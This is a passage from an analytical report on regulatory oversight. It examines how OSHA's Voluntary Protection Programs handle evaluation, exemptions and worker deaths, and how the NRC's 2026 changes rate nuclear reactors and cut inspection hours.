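At the end of the visit, the team must agree on a recommendation. It can recommend Star or Merit, or return the application. An employer whose application is returned can reapply after meeting the requirements for at least a year. The regional administrator passes the recommendation to the head of OSHA, the Assistant Secretary, who makes the final decision.

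Star status has no time limit. Merit lasts up to three years, and a Merit site must reduce its injury rates to the Star standard within the first two. OSHA allows a second Merit term only in rare cases, such as after a natural disaster. A third level, Demonstration, is for employers with strong systems that don't fit the usual rules. OSHA can use it to test an alternative approach for up to five years, and can then change the Star requirements if the test succeeds.

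The exemption from programmed inspections is the same at each level. It lasts as long as the site participates, unless the employer asks to stay on the inspection lists. For a mobile contractor, it covers work within the approved area. OSHA still conducts unprogrammed inspections, including after some reports of severe injuries. The employer must follow the same safety standards as its competitors, and OSHA can still cite and fine it.

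Each participant sends OSHA its self-evaluation and injury figures by 15 February every year. A Star site gets its first re-evaluation 30 to 42 months after approval, and later ones every three to five years. A regional administrator can postpone a visit if the office is too busy. At sites with good records, OSHA can use a shorter procedure that concentrates on what has changed since the last visit. Merit sites normally get a visit every 12 to 18 months.

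When a Star site's three-year rate rises to or above the industry average in all three comparison years, OSHA puts the site on a two-year plan to bring the rate down rather than ending its Star status immediately. If the rate has gone up after the first year, OSHA encourages the site to withdraw. This is reasonable for small sites, where one bad year may be chance. At a large site, a rate that high is much stronger evidence of a problem, yet OSHA allows the same two years. A death starts a separate procedure that can end in termination.

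### Evaluators from other VPP sites

Since 1994, OSHA has staffed its evaluation teams partly with Special Government Employees, who are mostly safety staff from other companies in VPP. OSHA trains and swears them in, and they can serve for up to 130 days a year. OSHA's current directive on them took effect on 25 March 2026, and Alaska's state safety agency (AKOSH) has reissued it as the *Special Government Employee (SGE) Program Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026). According to the directive, OSHA uses these employees because its own resources are limited.

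They do reduce the staff time OSHA needs, though probably not by enough for the exemption to save time overall. OSHA's figures for 2025 work out to about six working days of an inspector's time per inspection. At a site in a dangerous industry, five years of exemption might save a quarter of an inspection, or about a day and a half. The four-day first visit would take more time than that even if the team leader were the only OSHA employee on it.

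The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest. These evaluators work for companies that benefit from VPP and will be re-evaluated in a few years, perhaps by a team that includes people from the site they are now judging. An evaluator might also go easy on a customer or hold back a competitor. Since the team has to reach a consensus, one lenient member could affect the result.

OSHA has several safeguards against this. AKOSH's version of the directive holds these evaluators to the same ethical and legal standards as federal employees and includes a confidential financial disclosure report among the application papers. A coordinator at OSHA's national office checks each assignment for conflicts. The VPP manual requires a federal or state employee to lead the team, unless the team is evaluating one of OSHA's own offices. An outside evaluator needs an exception from the regional administrator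 to take the main responsibility for process safety at a chemical site.

These rules should catch an evaluator who owns shares in the company or does business with it. They do less to address the interest all VPP companies share in keeping the program easy to stay in. Requiring OSHA to lead the team helps, but only one member has to be a government employee. Requiring a majority of government employees would be a stronger safeguard, but it would take more of OSHA's time. An engineer who runs a similar plant may also notice things that a general inspector would miss, so removing these evaluators might not improve the visits.

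### Elite and Emeritus

The 2026 manual adds two honours for long-standing participants, which affect oversight in quite different ways. VPP Elite is for sites with 15 or more consecutive years of Star status, and VPP Emeritus is for those with 25 or more.

| | Star | Elite | Emeritus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive Star years required | None | 15 | 25 |
| Still in VPP | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exempt from programmed inspections | Yes | Yes | No |
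| Routine evaluation visits | Every three to five years | Every seven to eight years | None |
| Yearly self-evaluation sent to OSHA | Yes | Yes, with extra questions | No |

Elite status brings lighter review. OSHA says it is meant partly to conserve staff resources so that the agency can support more applicants. To qualify, a site must have had no work-related employee deaths, serious citations, conditional status or unreported severe injuries in the previous five years. It must also support at least one employee who serves as an evaluator. A site that stops meeting the conditions returns to ordinary Star status within 30 days and must wait five years to regain Elite.

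The injury test for Elite is stricter than the one for Star, because the site's rates must be below the industry's in each of the five years. Chance also strongly affects the result. With an industry average of 2.4, a site with half the average risk would fail the test about half the time if it had 50 workers, and about a third of the time if it had 250.

But a clean record is weaker evidence of safety at a site exempt from programmed inspections. The site can go five years without a serious citation because no inspector has come, and OSHA then treats the lack of citations as a reason to visit even less. A site can also change its managers and much of its workforce in eight years. OSHA requires participants to report major changes in management or ownership and can visit early when it learns of one, but a gradual decline might show up only in the site's own reports. OSHA plans to review Elite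 after five years and may end it if too few sites join.

Emeritus status may reduce oversight, even though the site leaves VPP and goes back on the programmed inspection lists. If the site has a 5 percent chance of a programmed inspection each year, it can expect one about every 20 years, instead of an evaluation every three to five. It also stops sending OSHA a yearly report. It gives up the VPP flag and the right to call itself a current participant. OSHA reasons that a site with 25 good years may no longer need regular evaluation. That may be true, but the agency will have little information to help it notice if it is wrong.

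### Recognition without relief, and the missing statute

The Safety Champions Program, another new scheme, began on 24 February 2026 and offers no relief from inspection. OSHA's *Safety Champions Program Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026) states that participation "has no impact on any OSHA enforcement activity". The program helps employers build a safety system around the same seven elements in three steps. Special Government Employees judge whether a participant has completed each step, usually without visiting. Employers who finish get a letter of recognition from the head of OSHA.

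Safety Champions could provide some evidence on whether recognition alone is enough to motivate employers. If many join, OSHA might not need to offer an exemption to get firms to improve their safety systems. The comparison with VPP would be imperfect, since Safety Champions is less demanding and less prestigious.

OSHA created all of this by directive. The new manual, which the Assistant Secretary signed on 21 May 2026, still relies on the 1970 Act, so the bill to make VPP permanent had evidently not become law by then. Without such a law, a future head of OSHA could abolish Elite or the inspection exemption by another directive. States that run their own versions of VPP don't have to adopt the 2026 changes, but they must tell OSHA within 60 days of the effective date whether they intend to.

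## Scaling the inspection of nuclear reactors to their performance

A reactor's quarterly rating determines how much inspection the NRC adds to the baseline. The NRC sets out the rules in an inspection manual chapter, *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), which it revised on 14 May 2026. The revision made it harder for a plant to lose a good rating, seven weeks after the Commission voted to cut the baseline.

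### Seven cornerstones

The NRC judges each plant in seven areas, which it calls cornerstones. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, the staff paper that proposed the cuts, groups them under three headings. Four cornerstones concern reactor safety:

- initiating events, meaning upsets that could lead to an accident
- mitigating systems, such as the pumps and generators that respond to an upset
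- barrier integrity, meaning the fuel cladding, coolant system and containment that hold radioactive material in
- emergency preparedness

Two more concern radiation, one for workers and one for the public. The seventh is physical protection against sabotage and intruders.

The plant's owner calculates the performance indicators for these cornerstones and sends them in about three weeks after each quarter ends. Fixed thresholds turn each number into a colour. One indicator counts unplanned scrams, or emergency shutdowns, for every 7,000 hours the reactor runs. It is green up to 3, white above 3, yellow above 6 and red above 25. A reactor that ran for 8,000 hours in a year with three unplanned scrams would score 2.6 and stay green. A fourth scram would raise the score to 3.5, which is white.

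Indicators take few resources to collect and leave little room for argument, but they cover only what can be counted and depend on accurate reporting. The NRC used to check the indicators under a separate inspection procedure. The 2026 changes fold that work into other procedures because, according to King, the checks rarely found an error that moved a plant to a different column.

For everything else the NRC relies on its resident inspectors and on visiting specialists from its regional offices.

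### How a finding gets its colour

When inspectors find a shortfall in a plant's performance, they first decide whether it is more than minor. If it is, the NRC grades it through the Significance Determination Process. For problems involving initiating events, mitigating systems or barrier integrity, the grade depends mostly on how much the problem raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. The NRC also considers the chance of a large early release of radioactive material, using thresholds one-tenth as high.

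| Colour | Added chance of core damage per year | Added chance of a large early release per year | Safety significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 10,000,000 | Very low |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | Low |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Moderate |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | Above 1 in 100,000 | High |

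The descriptions in the last column have become milder. In the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2021), white meant "low-to-moderate" and yellow meant "substantial".

The grade depends on how long a fault lasted as well as how bad it was. Suppose a broken backup generator raises the chance of core damage by 1 in 10,000 per year while it stays broken. After 30 days, the added risk is about 8 in a million, which is graded white. After 60 days, it is about 16 in a million, which is graded yellow. A plant that finds its own faults quickly therefore tends to get better colours.

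This calculation doesn't work for a poor emergency drill or a gap in a fence. For emergency preparedness, radiation and security, the NRC instead grades findings mostly by set criteria, such as whether the problem would have defeated an important part of the emergency plan.

### The five columns

The Action Matrix combines the colours into a single rating with a set response. These are the NRC's current rules:

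| Column | What puts a plant there | Inspection beyond the baseline | Who at the NRC meets the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee Response | Nothing worse than green, except white findings that the plant identified itself | None | Nobody |
| 2. Regulatory Response | One or more other white inputs | Procedure 95001 | A branch chief or division director |
| 3. Degraded Performance | One yellow input | Procedure 95002 | The regional administrator |
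| 4. Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone | Two or more yellow inputs, or one red | Procedure 95003 | The Executive Director for Operations, and the Commission, normally within six months |
| 5. Unacceptable Performance | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the owner can or will protect the public | A shutdown order, then a separate process for plants that are shut down | The Executive Director for Operations and the Commission |

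The owner of a plant in Columns 2 to 4 must find out why the problem happened and fix it, and NRC inspectors check that work in an added inspection. Under procedure 95001, they review the owner's explanation and fix. Under 95002, they also check for themselves how far the problem extends and whether weak safety culture contributed to it. Under 95003, they examine the plant much more broadly and either assess its safety culture themselves or validate an outside assessment. The NRC then sets out the owner's promised improvements in a formal letter.

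Column 5 has no numerical trigger. The NRC's examples of what could put a plant there include repeated serious violations of the licence and managers who keep failing to fix known problems. A plant would normally pass through Column 4 first, but the NRC can skip that step.

The 2026 revision keeps more plants in the better columns. Under the 2021 rules, three white inputs in one cornerstone put a plant in Column 3, and until 2015 two were enough. Now no number of white inputs can put a plant in Column 3. This fits badly with the risk thresholds. Three white findings that each add 9 in a million to the risk of core damage leave the plant in Column 2, even though they add 27 in a million in total, while a single finding that adds 11 in a million puts it in Column 3. Adding the risks is only a rough guide, but the combined risk could well be higher than the sum if the faults overlapped in time.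 The NRC still expects the owner to look for shared causes when several white inputs fall in the same cornerstone.

The NRC has also dropped a rule on persistent problems. Under the 2021 manual, a cornerstone counted as a "repetitive" failure if it stayed degraded for more than five quarters and had further white inputs. Column 4's name still includes the word, but a plant can now stay in Column 3 indefinitely, though the Commission may invite its owner to a meeting after three years.

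In the other change, the NRC decided in January 2026 that white findings identified by a plant's own staff should no longer affect the plant's column. *Change Notice 26-022* (2026) explains that inspectors follow up on these findings during baseline inspection instead. The NRC probably wants to reward owners for looking for problems, and it already made a similar exception for old design errors that owners uncover voluntarily. But two plants with the same fault can now be in different columns depending on who noticed it. The column now reflects both how serious a plant's faults are and how well the plant finds them itself, and an outsider can't separate the two.

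### One plant's route down and back

The table follows one of the invented plants the NRC uses to illustrate its rules, with an all-green quarter added at the start and a successful inspection added at the end.

| Quarter | What happens | Column | Added inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of year 0 | All inputs are green | 1 | None |
| First quarter of year 1 | The NRC identifies a white finding | 2 | 95001 required |
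| Second quarter | The white finding is still open | 2 | 95001 required |
| Third quarter | Inspectors complete 95001 and close the white finding, but a yellow input begins in the same cornerstone | 3 | 95002 required |
| Fourth quarter | The yellow input is still open | 3 | 95002 required |
| Early in year 2 | Inspectors complete 95002 and are satisfied | 1 | None |

The owner dealt with the white finding properly, but one yellow input is enough to put a plant in Column 3. If the later input had been white, the plant would have stayed in Column 2. If another yellow input had begun before inspectors closed the first, the plant would have gone to Column 4.

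A plant can enter Column 4 retrospectively. The NRC may take months to settle a finding's colour, and it then backdates the finding to the first day of the quarter in which inspectors presented it to the owner. In another of the NRC's examples, inspectors close a yellow finding in the middle of the first quarter and identify a new problem in March, which the NRC grades yellow near the end of June. Both findings then count as open on 1 January, so the plant moves to Column 4 and needs the largest supplemental inspection, even though the owner had already fixed the first problem.

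Until 2023, a finding normally counted for four quarters. It now counts until the plant passes the supplemental inspection, so an owner that makes good repairs quickly can return to Column 1 within months. In the worked example, the old rule would have kept the yellow input open until the end of June in year 2. An appealed finding counts until the NRC changes its decision.

A plant can't avoid the added inspection by waiting for a bad quarter to drop out of an indicator's average. If a white indicator returns to green before the inspection, the NRC opens a white finding in its place. To return to Column 1, the plant must close every input that counts against it, and the move takes effect on the date of the inspectors' final meeting with the owner.

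Leaving Column 4 takes longer because the owner must also complete the improvements listed in the NRC's letter, and inspectors must confirm them. For up to two years afterwards, the regional office can spend up to 200 more hours checking that the improvements last.

The NRC can depart from the matrix in rare cases, for example when the matrix calls for a response that makes no sense for a new type of problem. The regional office proposes the departure, the Executive Director for Operations approves it, and the NRC publishes the reasons. A departure can make the response stronger or weaker, but it can't change the plant's column. Officials therefore have much less discretion than they had under SALP, the rating system that the ROP replaced.

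### Ninety of 95 reactors in the top column

Few plants now follow this route. In the NRC's results for 2022, 87 of 93 reactors were in Column 1. In the 2025 results, 90 of 95 were in Column 1 and the other five were in Column 2, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. Waterford in Louisiana returned to Column 1 during the year after resolving problems of low safety significance.

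More reactors are now in the top column because worse-than-green results have become rare. By King's count, the NRC issued about 70 percent fewer worse-than-green findings per year after 2015 than between 2000 and 2014. Such indicators fell by 86 percent between the same periods.

Most reactors are in the same column, so the rating can't show which of them are safer. If you pick two of the 95 reactors at random, there is only about a 10 percent chance that they are in different columns.

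The rating was originally meant to identify plants that need extra inspection, so having nearly every plant in Column 1 isn't a serious problem for that purpose if nearly every plant is good enough. It would be a serious problem for earned relief, because if the NRC wanted to inspect only its ten best plants less, it couldn't identify them by their columns. A Column 1 rating is also weak evidence that a plant has no hidden fault, since inspectors may have missed one, as they missed severe corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio until 2002.

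The NRC does have a finer measure, a count of findings that involve human performance or the way a plant finds and fixes its problems. Most of these findings are green. Twenty of the first type or twelve of the second in a year make a "theme". If the same theme appears in three assessments in a row, the NRC formally raises it with the owner. None of this changes the plant's column, but the count can reveal a decline before anything serious happens.

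This measure will probably become less sensitive. Under the screening test that the Commission approved in March 2026, a problem is generally more than minor only if it had an actual impact, such as making a safety system inoperable. An error that reduces a safety margin without disabling the equipment will count as minor. The owner still has to correct it, but it won't become a finding. Fewer plants will reach 20 or 12 findings unless the NRC lowers those numbers, which the Commission told its staff in January to reconsider.

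### What the Commission cut

The ADVANCE Act of 2024, the statute behind the cuts, was meant to speed up the building of new reactors, and it required the NRC to report on specific improvements to its inspection programmes. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, directed the agency to revise the ROP to "reduce unnecessary burdens". Neither set a target for inspection hours, so the NRC chose how large the cuts would be.

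The NRC made its first reduction on 1 July 2025. Each inspection procedure gives a range for how many items to check, and it told inspectors to check the minimum instead of aiming for the middle, as they normally had. The larger changes followed in 2026, and the revised manual chapter for the baseline, *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), took effect on 1 July that year.

The table gives the staff's estimates of yearly baseline hours at a typical two-reactor site.

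| Area | Before the changes | Staff proposal | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | 30% |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | 56% |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | 38% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | 48% |
| Problem-solving, indicators and events | 327 | 165 | 50% |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | 38% |

The Commission separately approved the security changes on 2 April, which included replacing eight of the 11 security procedures, according to the NRC's decision.

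The final cut is probably larger than the official 38 percent. The staff had proposed a 175-hour engineering inspection every year, but the NRC's decision of 25 March made it every three years, which saves another 117 hours a year. The staff had also wanted to drop a team inspection of how plants find and fix problems. The Commission kept it, but with a smaller team and only every three years. That inspection would have to take about 350 hours each time to offset the extra saving on engineering.

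Engineering inspection therefore falls from about 280 hours a year to 58, a cut of nearly 80 percent. Its main purpose is to find design flaws in safety equipment that daily walks around the plant may not reveal. The NRC introduced the previous version of the inspection only in 2023 and planned to review it after four years. The Commission suspended that review and ordered a review of the new version instead.

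### Whether the industry's record justifies the cut

The nuclear industry argues that plants have become much safer while inspection has hardly changed. Its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, pressed for reform in three letters that the NRC's staff considered, and the staff largely accepted the argument. King reports that events which could have led to core damage have fallen by about 60 percent since 2000. Since 2020, unplanned shutdowns have occurred at about half the rate of the ROP's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. Baseline inspection hours had fallen by only 7 percent. In *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Wright called the staff's analytical foundation strong.

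The staff also argued that some inspections found little for the effort they took. Over ten years, inspectors made 972 findings under the procedure on how plants find and fix problems. Twelve were white, and none of those came from the large team inspection held every two years. Engineering inspections each occupied six or seven inspectors and many of the plant's own engineers.

The most detailed criticism is in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*. Crowell voted for the changes but called the comparison of hours somewhat misleading. Baseline inspection peaked near 2,400 hours a year between 2007 and 2012, and the NRC had already cut it by about 16 percent from that peak. The staff's proposal would leave it at roughly half the peak.

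Crowell also rejected the argument that a lack of white findings shows the team inspection is useless, because the inspection's purpose is to check that the plant's system for correcting problems works. He thought the inspection would matter more under the new screening test, because many problems will now appear only in the plant's own records. He opposed any move away from yearly engineering inspections before a thorough review. The Commission kept the team inspection but overrode him on the engineering inspections.

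The staff also disagreed among themselves. The sign-off sheet for King's paper shows that the signatory for Region III, one of the NRC's four regional offices, did not concur. A non-public enclosure contains a formal objection to the new screening test.

The safety trends are good evidence that the fleet has improved. They are much weaker evidence that it would stay as safe with less inspection, because the improvement happened while the NRC was inspecting at the old level. King attributes part of the fall in worse-than-green findings to changes in how the NRC grades security problems, and much of the rest to plant modifications that make equipment failures less dangerous. Those modifications are a real gain in safety and probably the best argument for cutting inspection hours, since they would remain if inspectors came less often. But they don't show that operators make fewer mistakes.

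If the chance of finding a hidden fault is proportional to the hours spent looking, the 38 percent cut in hours would make the average time to find one about 60 percent longer. For faults that only an engineering inspection would catch, that time would be almost five times as long. The NRC hopes to keep delays shorter than this by choosing more carefully what to inspect, and it may succeed. But its staff listed missed design faults and delays in spotting early signs of decline among the disadvantages of their own proposal.

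The cuts remove about 230 hours of resident inspectors' baseline work per site, and the NRC staff want these inspectors to help with other inspections, including supplemental ones. But the staff also expect the cuts to reduce the number of regional inspectors. The NRC's decision calls for training regional inspectors to work on licensing, as the agency shifts resources there from oversight. Crowell points out that investigators partly blamed the Three Mile Island accident on the NRC's preoccupation with licensing new plants.

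The Commission allowed the staff to restore inspections if safety declines significantly, and the staff aim to finish a review of the new baseline by December 2028. If that review relies on inspection findings, it will be hard to interpret, because fewer inspections and a higher threshold for recording problems will reduce findings even if plants get no safer. The NRC would learn more from unplanned shutdowns and equipment failures, which don't depend on how thoroughly inspectors look, but these may come too late to serve as a warning. Crowell wanted the staff to explain by the end of 2026 what would count as evidence that the changes had weakened oversight.

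### The industry's own ratings stay out of the matrix

Like the NRC, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) evaluates US reactors. The industry set it up after Three Mile Island, and it sends teams of experienced staff from other plants to assess each site. INPO doesn't publish its ratings.

Under the NRC's rules, only performance indicators and the agency's own inspection findings determine a plant's column in the Action Matrix. An INPO rating therefore can't earn a plant less inspection, or by itself bring more.

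INPO's evaluators have the same conflict of interest as the company staff who serve on VPP evaluation teams, but OSHA makes the final decision on VPP sites. The NRC would have less control over a rating that INPO had already decided, and the public couldn't check a column based partly on confidential judgements. But INPO's teams may notice differences between plants that the NRC's columns don't capture.

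Crowell regards INPO's work as a complement to the NRC's inspections, not a replacement. Less NRC inspection will probably mean more reliance on INPO in practice, even if the matrix stays the same. The Commission has told its staff to consider, after the 2028 review, whether the NRC's agreement with INPO needs updating.

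## Deciding whether a VPP site keeps its status after a death

The NRC sets out in advance how it will respond when a reactor's rating falls, while OSHA leaves more to its officials' judgement. When a worker dies at a VPP site, which OSHA has called exemplary, officials have to decide whether the site should keep its status and the exemption from programmed inspections that comes with it. In the 2000s they usually let the site stay in the program, and the program's files contain no record of why.

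### Thirty sites and 32 deaths

The best evidence on these decisions comes from the GAO's May 2009 audit, which three congressional committee chairs requested. The auditors drew a random sample of 184 case files from Star sites in the federal program, enough to estimate percentages to within seven percentage points. They also examined every federal VPP site where OSHA reported a death between January 2003 and August 2008, and compared each site's VPP file with OSHA inspectors' enforcement records. They interviewed officials in all ten OSHA regions.

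OSHA's national office had to ask its regions for a list of the deaths. The GAO then found another site that the regions had left out and warned that there might be more.

The auditors found that 32 workers had died at 30 sites. None of the 30 VPP files showed how the region's VPP staff had responded, so the auditors had to rely on inspection records and what the staff told them.

| What happened to the site's status | Sites |
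|---|---|
| Stayed in VPP until its next scheduled evaluation | 17 |
| Went on one-year conditional status | 5 |
| Withdrew voluntarily | 5 |
| No VPP review yet, because the enforcement investigation was unfinished | 3 |

OSHA terminated none of these sites. Of the 27 whose cases had been settled, 63 percent stayed in the program with no change until the next scheduled visit, which for a Star site could be years away. Five, or about one in five, left the program. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a one-in-five chance of losing status was too small to deter a violation.

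Conditional status is a form of probation. Under OSHA's current rules, the site has 90 days to fix whatever has fallen below the Star standard and must then keep it fixed for a year. OSHA evaluates the site again 12 to 15 months after telling it of the change in status. The site remains in VPP during that time, so it keeps its exemption.

Of the 17 sites that stayed in VPP, one had three separate deaths in just over five years. Another kept its Star status after inspectors found ten violations related to a death. They classed seven of the violations as serious, meaning there was a substantial probability of death or serious physical harm. One of the others concerned discrepancies in the site's injury log.

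### Why the regions could keep sites so easily

The regional administrator, who heads one of OSHA's ten regions, decided whether a site stayed in VPP after a death. Under OSHA's manual, regional staff were to review the site's safety system and consider whether the site should keep its status. But the administrator chose whether to send an evaluation team back, and the manual didn't require anyone to record the region's decision or its reasons.

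Enforcement inspectors investigated each death and kept their own records, but their reports didn't have to go into the VPP file. A headquarters official reading that file might not learn that anyone had died. Some regional staff had asked headquarters for guidance on what to record. The auditors found that the manual didn't cover this, although the official in charge of VPP had told them it did.

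Headquarters also did little to check the regions' other work. In OSHA's 2007 figures, 12 percent of VPP sites had at least one three-year injury rate above their industry's average. One site had a rate of 10.0 in an industry that averaged 2.4. Another site's rate was 7.5 points above its industry's average and had been above average in each of the previous four years, yet it was still a Star site. The regions were supposed to put such sites on a plan to reduce their rates or on conditional status, but headquarters didn't ask whether they had.

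The evaluation visits had gaps too. In almost 80 percent of cases, regions had not obtained the written approval they needed to look at workers' medical records, so they couldn't properly verify the site's injury rates. Under a pilot scheme, two regions evaluated only one or two of the four elements that then made up a safety system. The GAO estimated that almost 10 percent of sites received one of these partial reviews between 2000 and 2006. OSHA later dropped the scheme because the elements were too closely connected to judge separately.

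Meanwhile, headquarters was pressing the regions to expand the program. Its targets for fiscal years 2003 to 2008 totaled 1,381 new federal sites. The regions approved 1,108 and missed the target every year. Several regional administrators told the GAO that they would struggle to expand further with the resources they had.

The regional VPP managers who recruited new sites also handled the follow-up after a death. They had a measurable goal for recruitment but none for follow-up, so follow-up probably got less attention. The GAO did not claim that the recruitment targets influenced any decision after a death, and a target for new sites doesn't directly penalise a region for removing an old one.

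### Whether a death shows that the safety system failed

There is a reasonable case against removing every site where someone dies. A good safety system reduces the chance of a death but can't eliminate it, so some deaths will occur even in a program that admits only good sites.

Going by the GAO's figures, federal VPP sites employed about half a million people on average during the period. The 32 deaths therefore amount to roughly one a year per 100,000 workers, compared with about four nationally. This comparison is too favourable to VPP, because the national count includes many deaths on roads and farms and among the self-employed, and the GAO's list may be incomplete. Even so, 32 deaths are not by themselves evidence of a failed program.

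Automatic removal would also affect large sites most. At one death a year per 100,000 workers, a site with 5,000 workers would have a death about every 20 years on average, and a site with 50 workers would have one every 2,000 years. The small site could be several times more dangerous for each worker and still be much less likely to lose its status.

Automatic removal might also make employers less candid. A firm that would lose its status by admitting a mistake has a reason to tell investigators less and to contest every citation, though probably few would hide a death, which is difficult to do. Some firms with dangerous work might decide not to join. It's unclear how large these effects would be.

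This defence doesn't fit the site with seven serious violations. Inspectors connected the death there to several serious hazards that managers had allowed, and the site's injury log was unreliable. The GAO concluded that safety deficiencies had contributed to deaths at some sites that stayed in the program.

The site with three deaths is harder to judge because the GAO doesn't give its size. If every federal VPP site had faced the same risk, there would have been only about a 1 in 200 chance of any site having three deaths in this period. But some VPP sites are huge, and at the average death rate, a naval shipyard with 10,000 workers would have about a 3 percent chance of three or more deaths. Bad luck is therefore possible, but three deaths should have been enough to prompt an early evaluation.

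For most of the other 15 sites, it's impossible to tell whether the defence applies, because the regions' files contained no reasons. A regional manager may have read the inspectors' report and sensibly concluded that the safety system was sound, or may have done nothing. If a death can be bad luck, OSHA needs to look at each case and record its reasons.

### Repairs between 2009 and 2017

OSHA largely accepted the criticism. In its reply, which the GAO printed with the audit, OSHA expressed concern about the cases and asked for the names of the companies so that it could review them. Headquarters evidently could not easily identify all the companies from its own records.

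In August 2009, Jordan Barab, then the acting head of OSHA, ordered the first reforms in *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs* (Barab, 2009). He gave the regions 30 days to carry out one set of changes and headquarters 45 days for another. One change required regions to document what they did after a death or other significant event. Another stopped evaluation teams from telling a site what they would recommend, which probably made it easier for the regional administrator to disagree with them.

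OSHA issued further memoranda until June 2011, requiring regions to tell headquarters immediately about a death and to put a summary of the enforcement case in the VPP file. Headquarters began auditing a selection of these files every year. The GAO eventually marked all three of its recommendations as implemented. It closed the one on measuring the program's performance after an OSHA working group had made 34 recommendations of its own, although OSHA had fully carried out only nine of those by March 2013.

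The working group consisted almost entirely of regional and local OSHA officials. ISHN's *OSHA task force proposes 34 VPP reforms* reports that the group found muddled guidance, inaccurate data and inconsistency between regions. The group's own report (OSHA, 2011) describes the agency's staff as "committed to the belief that VPP is effective" at every participant's workplace. That commitment may help them run the program well, but it could also make it harder for them to accept that a particular site should leave.

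Press coverage added to the pressure. Safety+Health's *Washington Update* reports that in 2011 the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit news organisation, investigated deaths at VPP sites and found that a database used to monitor the program had not recorded some of them. ISHN's *OSHA weakens Voluntary Protection Programs integrity* quotes a count, apparently from the same investigation, of at least 80 worker deaths since 2000. Inspectors found serious violations in at least 47 of those cases.

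*OSHA Weakens Voluntary Protection Programs Integrity* (Barab, 2018) repeats more of these figures. At least 65 percent of the sites where a worker had died were still in VPP. Where OSHA found a violation after a death, the company ultimately paid about $8,000 on average. The 65 percent figure is close to the GAO's 63 percent, but the two are not independent because they cover some of the same deaths.

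Serious violations in at least 59 percent of cases suggest that the GAO's worst example was not an isolated one. This doesn't prove that the violations caused the deaths, since a close inspection of any large workplace may turn up something serious. But OSHA had presented these workplaces as models for their industries, so a serious violation counts more heavily against their VPP status than it would against an ordinary site's record. With fines of $8,000, losing that status could easily have been the larger penalty if OSHA had been willing to impose it.

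OSHA tightened the rules again on 4 June 2013 (ABC, *OSHA Makes Changes to Voluntary Protection Program*, 2013). If a death or a catastrophe, defined as an event that put three or more workers in hospital, led to an enforcement inspection, OSHA would make the site "inactive" within ten days. If OSHA then judged the death to be work-related, it would send the site, within ten days of finishing the enforcement case, a notice of intent to terminate its participation (ISHN, *OSHA cracks down on VPP companies with fatalities*).

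A willful violation, which an employer commits knowingly or with plain indifference to the law, triggered the same notice even if nobody had died. So did being on OSHA's list of severe violators. For less serious citations, the region reviewed the case and told headquarters whether it recommended termination, according to Modern Contractor Solutions. A site could appeal a notice to the head of OSHA, so not every notice led to removal. But the default had changed, and a site with a work-related death now had to argue to stay in the program.

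That December, the Labor Department's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, found in *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) that OSHA's controls were not sufficient to keep only exemplary sites in VPP. Thirteen percent of participants had remained despite injury rates above their industry's average or citations for breaking safety standards, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA's VPP controls are insufficient*. OSHA's policy allowed a site with high injury rates to stay for up to six years.

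In its reply to the Department of Labor OIG, OSHA agreed with the recommendations and acknowledged some deficiencies and inconsistencies, but it defended the vast majority of VPP sites and maintained that it was generally following its procedures. That last point is a weak answer to the criticism, because following the procedures doesn't solve the problem if they let a site stay in VPP for six years with a high injury rate.

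The audit covered fiscal 2012, which was too early to test the 2013 rule but after most of the memoranda that the GAO accepted as implementing its recommendations. The 13 percent includes sites with citations, so it is not directly comparable with the GAO's 12 percent. Still, the similarity suggests that the memoranda had not yet done much to remove weak sites.

A second audit, Department of Labor OIG (2017), was more encouraging. It found that 23 of 1,410 participants reported a death or catastrophe between July 2013 and September 2016, and that OSHA's VPP staff followed up appropriately on all 23. But the auditors had no assurance that staff had followed up on every death or catastrophe involving a contractor's workers.

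These cases amount to about 0.5 percent of participants a year, roughly the same as in the period the GAO studied, although the later count also includes catastrophes. The reforms seem to have improved OSHA's response to deaths, but nothing suggests they made deaths less common.

### The 2018 retreat

On 30 May 2018, OSHA revised the 2013 policy so that regions no longer had to issue a notice automatically and had 30 days after issuing citations to send one. JD Supra's *Strengthening Its Cooperative Approach* describes the new approach as more deferential and conciliatory.

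OSHA's *Further Improvements to VPP* (2018) also limited the test for termination to deaths that were "work-related (program-related)". This seems to reflect the argument that a death shouldn't count against a site unless it reveals something about the site's safety system. The argument is sound, but the change gave the regions back much of the discretion they had used so poorly in the 2000s, though they now at least had to keep records and report deaths to headquarters.

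The 2017 audit can't show how the regions have used this discretion, because every case it examined came before the change.

### What happens after a death under the 2026 manual

The current manual drops the words "program-related" but keeps the discretion. The procedure for a death among the site's own employees has six steps:

1. The employer reports the death, and OSHA's local office starts an enforcement inspection. The regional office notifies headquarters.
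2. Within 30 days of the report, the regional office changes the site's status to "Inactive Pending Inspection". It asks the site to take down its VPP flag and plaque, and the site's staff can't serve on evaluation teams in the meantime.
3. OSHA finishes its inspection and decides whether the death was work-related and whether to issue citations.
4. If the death was work-related and OSHA has issued citations, regional officials meet the site's managers, nearly always in person. They discuss the death and the state of the safety system, and the managers can explain why the site should stay.
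5. The regional administrator decides whether the site still qualifies. If it does not, the site can withdraw. If it refuses, the administrator sends a notice of intent to terminate, within 30 days of the citations.
6. The site has 30 days to withdraw or appeal to the Assistant Secretary, who heads OSHA. Headquarters staff then have 30 days to prepare the case, once they have the information they need, and the Assistant Secretary makes the final decision.

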